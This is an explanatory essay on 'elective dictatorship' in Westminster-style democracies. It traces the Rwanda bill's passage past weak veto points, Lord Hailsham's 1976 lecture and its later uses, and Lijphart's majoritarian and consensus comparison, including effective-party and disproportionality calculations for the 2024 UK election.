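# Elective dictatorship and democracies that rely on norms instead of formal veto points

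## How Westminster-style government works and how few can block it

The Westminster system is a form of parliamentary government that developed in Britain and spread to Canada, Australia, New Zealand and many other former British colonies. Voters elect the members of a lower house, such as the House of Commons in Britain. Whoever can command a majority there becomes prime minister and picks the other ministers, nearly all of them from Parliament. The same people therefore run the government departments and control the votes that make the law. The phrase "elective dictatorship", which the Conservative politician Lord Hailsham made famous in 1976, describes the worry that very little may be able to stop such a government between elections.

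Voters do not choose the prime minister directly. Andy Burnham won a seat in the Commons in June 2026 at a by-election (a vote to fill one vacancy), according to the House of Lords Library's *Debate on proposals for a written constitution* (2026). By the start of September, he was due to answer questions there as prime minister, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026). There was no general election in between. The Labour Party already held most of the seats, so its new leader became prime minister. A majority can also bring a government down by passing a motion of no confidence, but that requires some of the government's own members to withdraw their support.

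Members of Parliament (MPs) seldom vote against their own party. Each party appoints whips, MPs who tell their colleagues how to vote and keep track of those who disobey. A persistent rebel can lose any hope of promotion and eventually the party's backing at the next election. Ministers must vote with the government or resign. The government also decides what the Commons debates on most days. For each of its bills, it asks the majority to approve a programme order, which limits the time for each stage.

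A bill is easier to block when it has neither whips nor government time behind it. The government was neutral on the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which would have legalised assisted dying, and gave MPs a free vote. They passed it by 314 votes to 291 in June 2025, according to the Hansard Society. In the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, a group of peers then tabled hundreds of amendments and the bill ran out of time (Macdonald, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*, 2026). Another MP reintroduced it in September 2026, but by early October it had been defeated (Mullock, *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt*, 2026).

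### Parliamentary sovereignty and the prerogative

A Commons majority matters so much in Britain because of parliamentary sovereignty, the doctrine that Parliament can make or repeal any law and no court can strike down its Acts. Young, in *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty*, finds no case in which a British court has done so. Under the traditional doctrine, the only limit is that a parliament cannot bind its successors. Young repeats an old classroom example in which Parliament could lawfully order the killing of all blue-eyed babies, and only MPs' consciences and voters' wishes prevent it.

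The doctrine also covers the constitution. Britain has no codified constitution, a single document that ranks above other law. Its constitutional rules are spread across statutes, court judgments and unwritten practice, and a simple majority in Parliament can change any of the statutes. Parliament passed the Fixed-term Parliaments Act in 2011 to stop the prime minister from choosing when to hold elections, and a later parliament repealed it. Burnham has said that his plans to move power out of London strengthen the case for a written constitution. According to the House of Lords Library, Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, replied that any written constitution worth the name would be supreme law that only a special procedure could change, which he thinks undesirable.

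Ministers also hold powers that do not come from statute. These prerogative powers belong to the Crown, but ministers mostly use them in the monarch's name, for example to make treaties and send troops abroad. Parliament can restrict or abolish any of these powers by passing an Act, but where it has not, ministers can act first and explain themselves afterwards.

### One bill and the people who could have stopped it

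A veto point is a place in the law-making or executive process where an actor can legally stop a decision. In the United States, a bill must get through two separately elected chambers and past a president whom neither chamber appoints, and a court may still strike it down. In a low-veto democracy, a government with a parliamentary majority faces few such points. The Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Bill is a good test of how few Britain has, because it met about as much institutional resistance as a government bill is likely to.

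Rishi Sunak's Conservative government wanted to send asylum seekers to Rwanda and have their claims decided there. In November 2023 the Supreme Court held the policy unlawful, because Rwanda might send refugees on to countries where they would face persecution. The government signed a new treaty with Rwanda on 5 December and introduced a bill two days later. The bill required every official and court to treat Rwanda as a safe country, whatever the evidence. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Bill* (2024) called this "constitutionally inappropriate", because it set a precedent for using legislation to reverse a court's findings of fact.

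The Commons could have killed the Safety of Rwanda bill with one vote, but passed it within six weeks. Westminster Brief's *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024* dates the second reading, the debate on a bill's principle, to 12 December and the third and final reading to 17 January. When the Lords later sent back amendments, the programme order limited debate on each batch to an hour. The government's vote barely changed. Valerie Vaz MP's *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Bill*, an opposition member's log of the votes, records MPs rejecting Lords amendments by 306 to 240. For the final night, 22 April, Vaz (2024) lists votes of 306 to 229 and 305 to 234.

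The Lords had a weaker power, though not a negligible one. Before 1911 they could reject almost any bill for good. Then in 1909 they blocked a budget, and the conflict that followed produced the *Parliament Act 1911*, which turned their veto into a power of delay. A second Act, in 1949, shortened the delay. The Lords can now hold up a money bill, one that deals only with taxation or public spending, for a month. For most other bills the government can go around them on these conditions:

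- The Commons passes the same bill in two successive sessions (a session usually lasts about a year), and both times the Lords reject it or fail to pass it in a form the Commons accepts.
- At least a year separates the Commons' second reading in the first session from its final vote in the second.
- The Lords receive the bill at least a month before the end of each session.

The Speaker, who presides over the Commons, then certifies that the bill meets the conditions, and no court may question the certificate. The shortest possible delay is about 13 months. Ministers cannot use this route for a bill that starts in the Lords or one that would extend a parliament beyond five years, so the Lords keep a full veto over postponing a general election by statute. The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* counts only seven bills that have become law this way apart from money bills, most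 recently the Hunting Act 2004. The threat of using this route is usually enough to make peers give way, because they see little point in defeating a bill that can pass without their consent the next year.

If the Lords had rejected the Rwanda bill outright, however, the government would have had to win a general election before it could override them. The Commons gave the bill its second reading on 12 December 2023, so it could not have passed the bill a second time until 12 December 2024. That parliament's five-year term was due to end on 17 December 2024, too soon to give the Lords the month they must have with the bill.

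A constitutional convention held them back. Such a convention is an unwritten rule that officeholders treat as binding although no court enforces it directly. Bruno's *The Salisbury-Addison Convention* traces this one to 1945, when Labour won a Commons majority of 146 and faced a House of Lords full of Conservative hereditary peers. The two parties' leaders in the Lords, Viscount Addison and Viscount Cranborne (later Marquess of Salisbury), reached an understanding about bills that carry out a promise in the winning party's manifesto. The Lords give such a bill a second reading, do not wreck it with amendments, and return it to the Commons in reasonable time.

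Sunak's bill did not obviously qualify, because ministers announced the Rwanda scheme in 2022, after the last Conservative manifesto in 2019. But a committee of both Houses had found in 2006 that the practice had widened, and that the Lords usually give a second reading to any government bill, whether or not it was a manifesto promise. Outright refusals are "extremely rare" (King 2024, *The House of Lords, Constitutional Propriety, and the Safety of Rwanda Bill*) and need special justification. Lord Lisvane, once the Commons' most senior official, told peers that he would not support voting down "even this Bill" at second reading (Parallel Parliament, *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Bill Debate*).

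So the peers amended the Safety of Rwanda Bill instead. A bill goes back and forth between the Houses until they agree on a text, which Parliament calls ping-pong. The Lords insisted on changes on 20 March, 16 April, 17 April and again on the evening of 22 April before giving way, according to UK Parliament's *Safety of Rwanda Bill completes passage through Parliament* (2024). They won a government commitment about people who had worked with British forces overseas, in places such as Afghanistan, but failed to get a rule that the Home Secretary must consult an independent monitoring committee before anyone could treat Rwanda as safe.

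The Lords do have some influence on policy. In research that King cites on 406 government defeats there between 1999 and 2012, about a fifth were judged to involve a major change to a major policy. Peers have also become more stubborn, at least across the three sessions that Bruno compares, with 7 bills going through 11 rounds of ping-pong in 2012–13 and 18 bills going through 33 rounds in 2022–23. Still, a prime minister has another way past them, because the monarch creates peers on the prime minister's advice and no law caps the number. In September 2026 Nigel Farage of Reform UK threatened to appoint "hundreds" to get the party's manifesto through, according to PoliticsHome's *Nigel Farage Threatens To Flood House Of Lords With Reform Peers* (2026).

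The treaty behind the bill was even harder to block, because ministers make treaties under the prerogative. Since 2010 they have had to lay most treaties before Parliament. The Commons can delay ratification by voting against it, and can do so repeatedly, but a Lords vote against it only obliges a minister to explain why the government is going ahead. A Lords committee said that ministers should not ratify the Rwanda treaty until further guarantees were in place, according to PoliticsHome's *Lords Eye Up Significant Revisions To Rwanda Bill*, and the House of Lords voted to support the committee. The government ratified the treaty anyway on 25 April 2024.

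The King gave the bill royal assent that same day. A bill legally needs royal assent to become an Act, but by convention the monarch always gives it. Queen Anne was the last to refuse, in 1708.

The remaining check was the courts, which can soften an Act but cannot strike it down. British judges read general or ambiguous words so as to preserve basic rights, and they expect Parliament to be explicit if it means to override a statute of constitutional importance. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they must interpret legislation, as far as possible, to fit the European Convention on Human Rights, and where they cannot, they may issue a declaration of incompatibility. Parliament can override all of these methods with sufficiently clear drafting, and the *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024* was very clear. Section 2 bars courts from hearing the argument that Rwanda is unsafe in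 general, "notwithstanding" any other rule of domestic law. Section 3 disapplies much of the Human Rights Act, more than any earlier Act had tried to, as the House of Lords Constitution Committee noted. Judges could still hear a claimant with compelling evidence about their own circumstances, and they could still declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, which would embarrass the government but not change the law. Claimants could also go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, although the Act let a minister decide whether to obey that court's interim orders.

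The strongest suggestion that a British court might refuse to apply an Act came in *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005). Opponents of the hunting ban argued that the Parliament Act 1949 was invalid because it had become law under the 1911 Act without the Lords' consent. They lost, but one of the judges, Lord Steyn, remarked that if Parliament tried to abolish judicial review, the courts might have to consider whether even a sovereign parliament could do that. Young points out that the remark does not bind later courts and concerns only exceptional circumstances. It is therefore not a reliable veto, though a government would be rash to ignore it.

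In the end voters stopped the scheme. Labour won the general election of July 2024 and dropped it.

### Formal vetoes and restraints that rest on norms

Formally, the Commons or the monarch could have vetoed the bill, and the Lords could have delayed it past an election. But the government's own supporters controlled the Commons, and convention kept the monarch and the Lords from using their powers. While many unwritten rules restrain governments, the Salisbury convention and the convention on royal assent restrain people who could otherwise block or delay a government's bills. There are good democratic reasons for both, since neither peers nor monarchs answer to voters. Because of these conventions, a British government with a secure majority has less to fear from formal vetoes than the law alone would suggest.

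The remaining limits on a government are mostly political. In *Review of the UK Constitution*, Sargeant, Coulter and colleagues (2023) call the system "self-regulating" in theory, because it depends on politicians being willing to hold back and facing political consequences when they do not. They give two glaring examples of recent governments testing these limits. Ministers proposed legislation that would break international law. They also repeatedly passed Acts on matters that Westminster had handed to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland without those legislatures' consent, although by convention Westminster does not normally legislate on such matters without it. Political checks did little to hinder either. A norm can be as effective as a veto for decades, but a government can break it without anyone's permission.

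### Four Westminster countries compared

Britain is near the low end of the range in the number of vetoes its government faces. The other large Westminster democracies inherited the same link between government and lower house, then added or removed vetoes.

| | UK | Canada | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second chamber | Unelected Lords; can delay most bills | Appointed Senate; can reject bills, rarely does | Elected Senate; can reject any bill | None |
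| Codified constitution | No | Yes, for the most part | Yes | No |
| Judicial strike-down | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Federalism | No; devolution by statute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Electoral system (lower house) | First past the post | First past the post | Preferential voting | Mixed-member proportional |

Under first past the post, the candidate with the most votes in each district wins the seat, which often gives one party a majority of seats on a minority of votes. Australians instead rank the candidates for their lower house, but those elections also usually produce a clear winner. They elect their Senate by proportional representation, and governments seldom control it. The Senate can reject any bill, including the budget, so a prime minister with a comfortable majority in the lower house may still spend much of a term bargaining with small parties in the Senate.

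Canada's main extra veto belongs to the courts, which since 1982 have been able to strike down laws that breach the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. A legislature can override certain Charter rights for up to five years at a time, but it must say so in the text of the law. In both federations, the constitution also reserves some subjects for the provinces or states, and the courts hold the national parliament to that division.

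New Zealand has the fewest formal vetoes of the four, with one chamber and no court that can strike down an Act. Its voters switched to proportional representation in the 1990s, and since then a single party has rarely won a majority. A prime minister who needs a coalition partner's votes to pass a bill has to bargain for them, even though the partner has no legal veto.

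## Hailsham's 1976 warning and how it has been used since

Lord Hailsham was a Conservative barrister and politician who served from 1970 to 1974 as Lord Chancellor, the cabinet minister who at that time headed the legal system and presided over the House of Lords. In October 1976, when his party was in opposition, he gave the BBC's Richard Dimbleby Lecture, titled "Elective Dictatorship". Churchill Archives Centre's *Elective Dictatorship* (2011), a catalogue entry for the letters he received about it, dates the lecture to 9 October, while TheTVDB's *Lord Hailsham* (2015), a television database entry, lists it as shown on BBC One on 14 October. The later date fits better with a letter of congratulation from 15 October and the text's publication in the BBC's magazine, *The Listener*, on 21 October.

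Labour had won the October 1974 election with a three-seat majority and well under half the vote, and James Callaghan replaced Harold Wilson as prime minister in the spring of 1976. Petley points out in *We are closer than ever to Hailsham's elective dictatorship* (2019) that Hailsham was warning about governments with slim majorities like this one. Hailsham thought that such a government lacked the authority to make sweeping changes because most voters had not supported it, but that the parliamentary system let it make them anyway.

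### The argument of the lecture

Hailsham began with parliamentary sovereignty. He said the only limits on it are "political and moral": the consciences of members, the need to face elections, and the checks and balances within Parliament. He spent most of the lecture explaining why he no longer trusted the checks within Parliament.

Hailsham argued that the Lords could no longer stop a determined government, so the sovereignty of Parliament had become in practice the sovereignty of the Commons. The government controlled the Commons through its majority and its whips. The majority was "becoming a tool in the hands of the cabinet", and the prime minister could threaten everyone with an election because he alone chose when to call one. At each step, the legal power stays as large as before, but fewer people control it. In a passage of the lecture quoted in *The ‘Elective Dictatorship’* (Aldons,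 2002), Hailsham called the result "absolute in theory, if hitherto thought tolerable in practice".

Hailsham thought the later steps were recent. Not long before, he said, the opposition and the government's own backbenchers had largely kept ministers under control, and debate had mattered. Now the whips and the party caucus made the decisions. He listed the civil service with the whips and the party machine as instruments that a government controls, rather than as a separate restraint.

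Hailsham also attacked the doctrine of the mandate, the idea that winning an election entitles a party to enact everything in its manifesto. He said parties write a manifesto like "an advertisement for patent medicine" and after the election treat it as "a pronouncement from Sinai". Activists then demand that the party carry out every pledge at once, however small its majority. The doctrine weakens the moral limits on power, since an MP with doubts about a bill can be told that the voters have already approved it. It also weakens the Lords, because the Salisbury convention requires peers to let manifesto bills through.

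### A written constitution as the remedy

Hailsham wanted "nothing less than a written constitution" that would limit what Parliament could do and provide political and legal means of enforcing those limits. Lord Tyler, a Liberal Democrat peer, lists Hailsham's other proposals in Lib Dem Voice's *Elective dictatorship* (2020). They included a bill of rights, a federal structure with devolution in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and a senate elected by proportional representation to replace the House of Lords.

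Tyler adds reform of the voting system. If that includes Commons elections, Hailsham can only have meant it as a subject for discussion. Lord Foot, a Liberal peer who had recently read the lecture, said in a 1980 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard that Hailsham had never agreed with the Liberals about proportional representation. In the same debate, Hailsham explained that he did not mind "the largest organised minority" running the executive, but objected to it also controlling a legislature with unlimited powers. He therefore wanted to limit the legislature's powers and have voters elect a second chamber by a different method.

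Hailsham was less clear about how much power judges should have. In *Disagreeing with Scarman* (1975), a review of a senior judge's lectures, he complained of "elected dictatorship by the temporary majority in the House of Commons". But he thought the public would find a society controlled by lawyers just as unacceptable, and warned that judicial control of policy tends to produce timid ministers. By October 1977 he viewed judges more favourably. In *Democracy and Judicial Independence*, a lecture in Canada, he welcomed their growing willingness to rule against ministers and called their independence a great bastion against absolute majority rule. A constitution with legally enforceable limits would have given judges many more occasions to rule against ministers.

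Hailsham expanded the argument into a book, *The Dilemma of Democracy*, in 1978. In *Bicyclist of the apocalypse*, a review of the book for the *Spectator*, Mount (1978) doubted that a written constitution would hold if a government were determined to break it. South Africa's constitution had entrenched clauses, which an ordinary majority could not change, and its judges used them against apartheid laws. The ruling National Party then packed the Senate with its supporters and got round the court.

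Mount also thought the new checks would stop good laws. The Conservative government of the early 1960s had abolished resale price maintenance, which let manufacturers dictate shop prices, but its majority fell as low as one vote during the bill's passage. The bill that took Britain into the European Community had also passed some votes only narrowly. Mount thought the price reform would have had no chance under Hailsham's constitution, and he doubted that Britain would have joined the Community. The usual argument against adding veto points is likewise that they block reforms as readily as abuses.

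### Earlier uses of the phrase

*The Times* used the phrase "elective dictatorship" in March 1870 to describe the doctrines of Giuseppe Garibaldi, the Italian nationalist general, though Hailsham often gets the credit for inventing it. Hailsham, then Quintin Hogg MP, used it in lectures in 1968 and 1969, when Labour was in power, as it was in 1976.

Mount traced earlier versions of the idea in a later talk, published in the Parliament of Australia's *Papers on Parliament No. 22*. In the 1860s the essayist Walter Bagehot compared the prime minister to an elected American president. Some twenty years later John Morley, a Liberal politician and biographer, wrote that a prime minister's power was "not inferior to that of a dictator", as long as the Commons stood by him. The socialist academic Harold Laski concluded from the political crisis of 1931 that Britain had an executive dictatorship,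 limited only by fear of a revolt in Parliament. Like Hailsham, Morley and Laski both saw MPs' willingness to desert their leaders as the limit on this power.

### What Hailsham did in office

The Conservatives returned to power under Margaret Thatcher in 1979, and Hailsham served as Lord Chancellor again until 1987. Critics have accused him of dropping the subject once his own party was in government. Aldons writes that he "changed his tune". A reader of Tyler's article, who used to set exam questions on the lecture, could not recall Hailsham referring to it again as a minister.

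In the 1980 debate, Hailsham largely agreed with Lord Foot that the constitution was breaking down under strain, and described a "gradual slide" from checks and balances to "elected dictatorship". He complained that his parliamentary colleagues and opponents had shown almost no interest in the subject. But he added that he had not been speaking for the government, "except marginally".

That December, The Christian Science Monitor's *Pressure builds in Britain for a written constitution* reported that Hailsham still saw merit in one. He saw a future Labour government as the danger. Labour's conference had just voted to abolish the House of Lords, and Tony Benn, the leading figure on the party's left, had suggested creating 1,000 peers to vote for its abolition.

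In 1981 a Conservative peer, Lord Alport, asked the Thatcher government to support a bill to protect the Lords. According to Hansard (1981), Lord Soames replied for the government that it would not propose such protection for the time being without also considering the chamber's membership and powers. Another peer reminded him of Hailsham's "exceptional" Dimbleby lecture. Lord Paget asked whether the exercise was futile, since the next Parliament could repeal the protection as easily as this one could pass it. Soames said only that it was not quite so simple. Paget's question applies equally to Hailsham's written constitution, unless courts and politicians come to accept that Parliament can bind itself.

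Aldons bases his charge on a 1982 article in which Hailsham still called the government's control of Parliament a "dangerous development" but did not use the phrase "elective dictatorship" or ask for a new constitution. He used the phrase again a year later, as a chapter title in *Hamlyn Revisited*, the published text of his lectures in the annual Hamlyn series on British law. The chapter's criticisms cover both parties. Hailsham said that Parliament passed about 450 pages of general legislation in 1911, but more than 3,000 both under Labour in 1975 and under the Conservatives in 1979–80. He added that major constitutional bills now got about two days of debate at second reading, whereas Gladstone's Irish Home Rule Bill had taken 16 nights, and that hardly any recent government had won a majority of the electorate, though almost all had claimed a mandate for their whole manifesto.

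By then, however, Hailsham had nearly dropped the remedy. He joked about the proposals of "dangerous radicals like Lord Hailsham", said that others had ignored or rejected most of his answers, and thought it might be unwise to repeat them. He still favoured an elected second chamber, but he now praised the unwritten constitution as "more flexible and sophisticated" than written ones with their rigid rules for amendment. If any of his reforms came, he expected them to come piecemeal and after a crisis. The charge against him is about half right, because he kept describing the problem while his own party governed but stopped pressing for the solution, which the cabinet he sat in did not adopt.

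### A phrase for the opposition

By then other people were using the phrase against the Conservatives. In 1984 a peer called the House of Lords the only restraint in Parliament on "the arrogance of an elective dictatorship" (Hansard, 1984). An academic whom Aldons quotes wrote in 1989 of a perceived drift, which some would call a gallop, towards elective dictatorship under Thatcher. In 2001, with Labour heading for a second landslide, Thatcher herself warned voters of an elective dictatorship, a warning Aldons dismisses as an obvious ploy to win votes. A few years later, when Gordon Brown was prime minister, a lecturer at the British Academy described the office as an absolute monarchy for a term of years.

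In 2019 Petley applied Hailsham's phrase to Boris Johnson, who had tried to suspend Parliament during the dispute over leaving the European Union. Both Houses had passed a law requiring Johnson to ask the EU for a delay if there was no deal. Johnson said the law bound him only "in theory", and another minister said the government would test what it required. This was alarming, but Hailsham's warning was about ministers who did as they liked because they controlled the Commons, whereas Johnson had just lost control of it and was hinting that he might not obey the new law.

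The description fitted better after Johnson won a large majority that December. A year later Tyler applied it to the government's plan to repeal the Fixed-term Parliaments Act, which would again let the prime minister choose the election date, a power that had troubled Hailsham. More recently critics have worried about what a Reform UK government could do without a written constitution to stop it. Johnson in 2019 and Nigel Farage in 2026 also threatened to appoint hundreds of peers, much as Benn had threatened to appoint 1,000.

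Lawyers have also continued the argument outside party politics. *The King's Prerogative 1622; the Prime Minister's Prerogative 2022*, a lecture by the former senior judge Lord Judge published by Inner Temple, places real power with "the Prime Minister in the Commons". Timothy Endicott, a law professor at Oxford, replied that the prime minister's position is not a structural defect. He thinks the real problems are narrower, such as Acts that give ministers excessive powers to change other Acts.

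### Aldons's case that the phrase is alarmist

Aldons, a former committee secretary in Australia's House of Representatives, goes further and calls "elective dictatorship" an alarmist expression that explains very little. His main targets are Harry Evans, the Clerk of the Senate, and David Hamer, who had sat in both houses. Both had applied the term to Australia, arguing that party discipline had destroyed responsible government, the arrangement in which a lower house can dismiss ministers who perform badly.

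Aldons answers that this arrangement had its golden age in the mid-nineteenth century, when few people could vote. As the working classes gained the vote, mass parties developed, and with them disciplined voting in parliament. Nobody can bring back the independent MPs of that time without abolishing modern parties or taking the vote away from most citizens. He also points out that Australian governments had to bargain with the Senate over the 1993 budget and later over a new sales tax, which a dictator would not have to do. And he finds that the proposed reforms don't fit the problems they are meant to solve. Hamer blames party control of the lower house but wants to reform the upper one, and complains that three years is too long to leave a government unchecked but recommends four-year terms.

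Most of this does little to weaken Hailsham's argument. Aldons himself notes that Hailsham was worried about a sovereign parliament, which Australia does not have. Hailsham's remedy also fits the problem he identified, since a constitution that limits Parliament deals directly with its unlimited legal power. The historical argument does count against his claim that debate had ruled the Commons "until recently", but he did not need that claim, because Parliament's legal power would be just as great if the whips had always been strong.

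Aldons's argument is stronger, for Britain as well, when he turns to restraints outside the formal constitution: public opinion, the press and the growing number of organised interest groups. British prime ministers also face the threat of rebellion and of removal by their own parties. Falconer (2024), in *The Gray's Inn Reading 2024*, took the quick removal of Boris Johnson and Liz Truss as a sign that this kind of accountability still works.

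The government Hailsham was attacking is good evidence for Aldons's argument. Within a year of Callaghan taking over, by-election defeats had wiped out its majority. It survived by making a sixteen-month pact with the Liberals and informal deals with Ulster Unionists and Scottish Nationalists. Mount observed in 1978 that it was struggling to pass any important legislation.

Hailsham combined two complaints, about weak mandates and unchecked power, that apply to different governments. A government with a majority of three has a weak claim to speak for the country, but a handful of its own MPs can defeat it. A government with a landslide majority can ignore that many rebels. As a warning about unchecked power, Thatcher's 2001 statement was therefore more apt than Hailsham's in 1976, whatever her motives.

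"Dictatorship" is still the wrong word for a government that voters can remove. But voters can act only at elections, and between elections much depends on whether the government's own MPs will rebel. Too few rebelled to stop the Rwanda bill. The election that ended the scheme came about ten weeks after the bill became law. If the bill had passed early in a parliament, ministers could have had four years or more to carry out the scheme.

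## Measuring concentrated power with Lijphart's two types of democracy

Hailsham based his argument on British history. Testing it across countries requires a measure of how concentrated power is in each, and evidence on whether countries that spread power out have better governments. The Dutch-American political scientist Arend Lijphart made the best-known attempt to provide both.

In *Patterns of Democracy*, Lijphart (2012) distinguishes two types of democracy by whose wishes the government should follow when citizens disagree. Majoritarian democracy follows the wishes of the majority, and puts power in the hands of a bare majority or, often, a party that won only a plurality. Consensus democracy follows the wishes of as many people as possible. It also accepts majority rule, but only as a minimum, and its institutions push politicians to share power and seek wider agreement.

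### Ten variables on two dimensions

Lijphart derived ten differences between the two types. Each is a scale, and a country can fall anywhere along it.

| Dimension | Variable | Majoritarian end | Consensus end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives-parties | Cabinet | One party with a majority | Broad coalition |
| Executives-parties | Executive and legislature | Executive dominates | Balance of power |
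| Executives-parties | Party system | Two parties | Many parties |
| Executives-parties | Electoral system | Disproportional | Proportional |
| Executives-parties | Interest groups | Free-for-all competition | Coordinated bargaining ("corporatism") |
| Federal-unitary | Levels of government | Unitary and centralised | Federal and decentralised |
| Federal-unitary | Legislature | One chamber | Two equally strong, differently chosen chambers |
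| Federal-unitary | Constitution | Simple majority can amend it | Only a larger majority can amend it |
| Federal-unitary | Final word on whether laws are constitutional | Legislature | Courts |
| Federal-unitary | Central bank | Depends on the executive | Independent |

The ten variables form two clusters, even though they all follow from one principle. A country's position on the executives-parties dimension does little to predict its position on the federal-unitary dimension. Lijphart's preferred explanation is that power can be spread in two ways. Coalition partners share it within one cabinet and have to reach agreement face to face, while a federal system or a constitutional court divides it between separate institutions.

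*Taking the multidimensionality of democracy seriously* (Bernauer, Bühlmann and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of each combination. The United Kingdom is majoritarian and unitary, while the United States is majoritarian but decentralised. Sweden combines proportional elections and coalitions with a unitary state, and Switzerland spreads power in both ways. Nearly pure majoritarian democracies are rare. Lijphart names only the United Kingdom, New Zealand until it adopted proportional representation in 1996, and, on the executives-parties dimension alone, Britain's former colonies in the Caribbean.

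Most formal veto points belong to the federal-unitary dimension, as do Hailsham's main remedies. His reforms would therefore have moved Britain a long way toward the federal end of that dimension, but left it near the majoritarian end of the executives-parties dimension, because he accepted government by the largest minority.

### Two formulas and the 2024 election

Two of the ten variables come straight from election results. One is the number of parties. A simple count would treat a party with one seat like a party with 400, so Lijphart used an index that weights parties by size. Trinity College Dublin, which publishes the values for many elections, traces it to a 1979 article by Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera. The effective number of parties, N, is

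N = 1 / Σsᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of seats that party i holds, written as a fraction of 1, and Σ means adding up the results for all parties. If two parties hold half the seats each, N is 1 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 2. If one party holds every seat, N is 1. Using shares of votes instead of seats gives the effective number of parties among voters.

The other index, which Michael Gallagher published in 1991, measures how far seats depart from votes:

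Disproportionality = √(½Σ(vᵢ − sᵢ)²)

Here vᵢ is party i's percentage of the vote and sᵢ is its percentage of the seats. The result is 0 if every party's percentage of seats matches its percentage of votes, and it can't exceed 100. Because the formula squares each gap, one large mismatch counts for more than several small ones.

The table below applies both formulas to the British general election of July 2024. The votes and seats come from UK Parliament's *Results for a UK general election on 4 July 2024 Great Britain* and, for the whole United Kingdom, from the IFES election database page *Election for British House of Commons*. The percentages are shares of the 28.8 million valid votes in the United Kingdom.

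| Party | Votes (%) | Seats | Seats (%) | Seat share squared (sᵢ²) | Gap squared (vᵢ − sᵢ)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 33.7 | 411 | 63.2 | 0.3998 | 872.1 |
| Conservative | 23.7 | 121 | 18.6 | 0.0347 | 25.9 |
| Reform UK | 14.3 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 182.9 |
| Liberal Democrat | 12.2 | 72 | 11.1 | 0.0123 | 1.3 |
| Green | 6.4 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.0000 | 33.4 |
| Scottish National Party | 2.5 | 9 | 1.4 | 0.0002 | 1.3 |
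| All others, taken separately | 7.2 | 28 | 4.3 | 0.0002 | about 1 |
| Total | 100 | 650 | 100 | 0.4473 | about 1,118 |

The effective number of parties in the Commons was 1 / 0.4473, or 2.24. The same calculation with vote shares gives about 4.8, which means that votes were divided about as much as they would be among nearly five parties of equal size. Disproportionality was the square root of half of 1,118, or about 23.6. Labour's surplus of seats accounts for more than three-quarters of the 1,118, and most of the rest comes from Reform UK, which won 4.1 million votes but only five seats. The Liberal Democrats won 72 seats with about 600,000 fewer votes than Reform UK because their votes were concentrated in constituencies they could win. *A System Out of Step*, a report by the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for proportional representation, says that disproportionality was the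 highest on record and that Labour and the Conservatives had their lowest combined share of the vote since the start of universal suffrage.

The effective number of parties (N) does not show whether one party has a majority, which matters for elective dictatorship. If one party holds 60% of the seats and eight others hold 5% each, N is 2.63. If three parties hold 45%, 45% and 10%, N is lower, at 2.41, even though no party can govern alone. Lijphart's separate variable for cabinet type partly makes up for this.

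### What Lijphart found in 36 democracies

Many political scientists believed that consensus democracies represent people better but majoritarian ones govern better, because a single party can decide quickly and consistently. Lijphart doubted the claim about governing. In *Effective Government and Policy-Making*, a chapter of the 2012 book, he points out that quick decisions can be bad ones, such as the poll tax, a local tax that Britain introduced in the 1980s and that nearly everyone now regards as a disaster. Policy may also swing back and forth when one party replaces another.

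To test this, Lijphart scored 36 long-established democracies, from India to Barbados, on both dimensions. He then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. He controlled for population size and economic development, which he measured with the human development index. He also removed extreme outliers. For example, he excluded Israel from the inflation figures because its prices rose by almost 400% in 1984. For growth, inflation and unemployment, he also left out the five smallest countries.

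Each regression coefficient is the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in consensus democracy on the executives-parties dimension. A typical consensus democracy and a typical majoritarian one are about two standard deviations apart, so Lijphart doubles the coefficient to compare them. The table shows doubled coefficients for some of the results in that chapter and the next, *The Quality of Democracy and a “Kinder, Gentler” Democracy*.

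| Outcome | Typical consensus democracy compared with typical majoritarian one | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness, 1996–2009 (−2.5 to +2.5) | 0.25 higher | 36 |
| Freedom from corruption, 2010 (0 to 10) | Almost 1 point higher | 35 |
| Consumer price inflation, 1991–2009 | 3 percentage points lower | 30 |
| Unemployment, 1991–2009 | 1.6 points lower (not significant) | 29 |
| Annual growth per person, 1991–2009 | 0.3 points lower (not significant) | 31 |
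| Economist Intelligence Unit democracy index, 2006–10 (0 to 10) | 0.5 higher | 34 |
| Women in the lower or only house, 2010 | 9 percentage points higher | 36 |
| Voter turnout, 1981–2010 | 6 percentage points higher | 36 |
| Public spending on welfare, 2005 | 4.7% of GDP higher | 22 |
| Prisoners per 100,000 people, 2010 | 59 fewer | 35 |

Consensus democracies also had less political violence, gave more foreign aid and were less likely to use the death penalty. Their incomes were more equal. Doubling the coefficient gives a gap of about 7 points on the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 100, though Lijphart puts the gap at more than 9.

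Consensus democracies did better on 16 of the 17 measures of governance and economic performance, and Lijphart counts nine of those results as statistically significant. But he used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and are easier to pass. Only the four inflation results would pass the more usual two-tailed test at the 5% level, and they come from two measures of inflation over two overlapping periods. The results on the quality of democracy are stronger, with 11 of 19 passing the two-tailed test. Lijphart does not claim that consensus democracies govern better in every respect. He concludes more firmly that majoritarian democracies do not govern better than consensus ones. The figures support this, although "proven beyond any doubt" is too strong for a sample of this size.

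Lijphart then ran the same regressions with the federal-unitary dimension and found only tiny effects, which pointed in both directions. Mount had feared that Hailsham's new vetoes would block good laws, but these results give no sign that countries with such vetoes perform worse, or that the vetoes improve everyday government. Hailsham, however, wanted vetoes to stop an occasional abuse of power, and a country's average inflation or corruption over many years is a poor test of whether they do.

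### Few countries, doubtful measures

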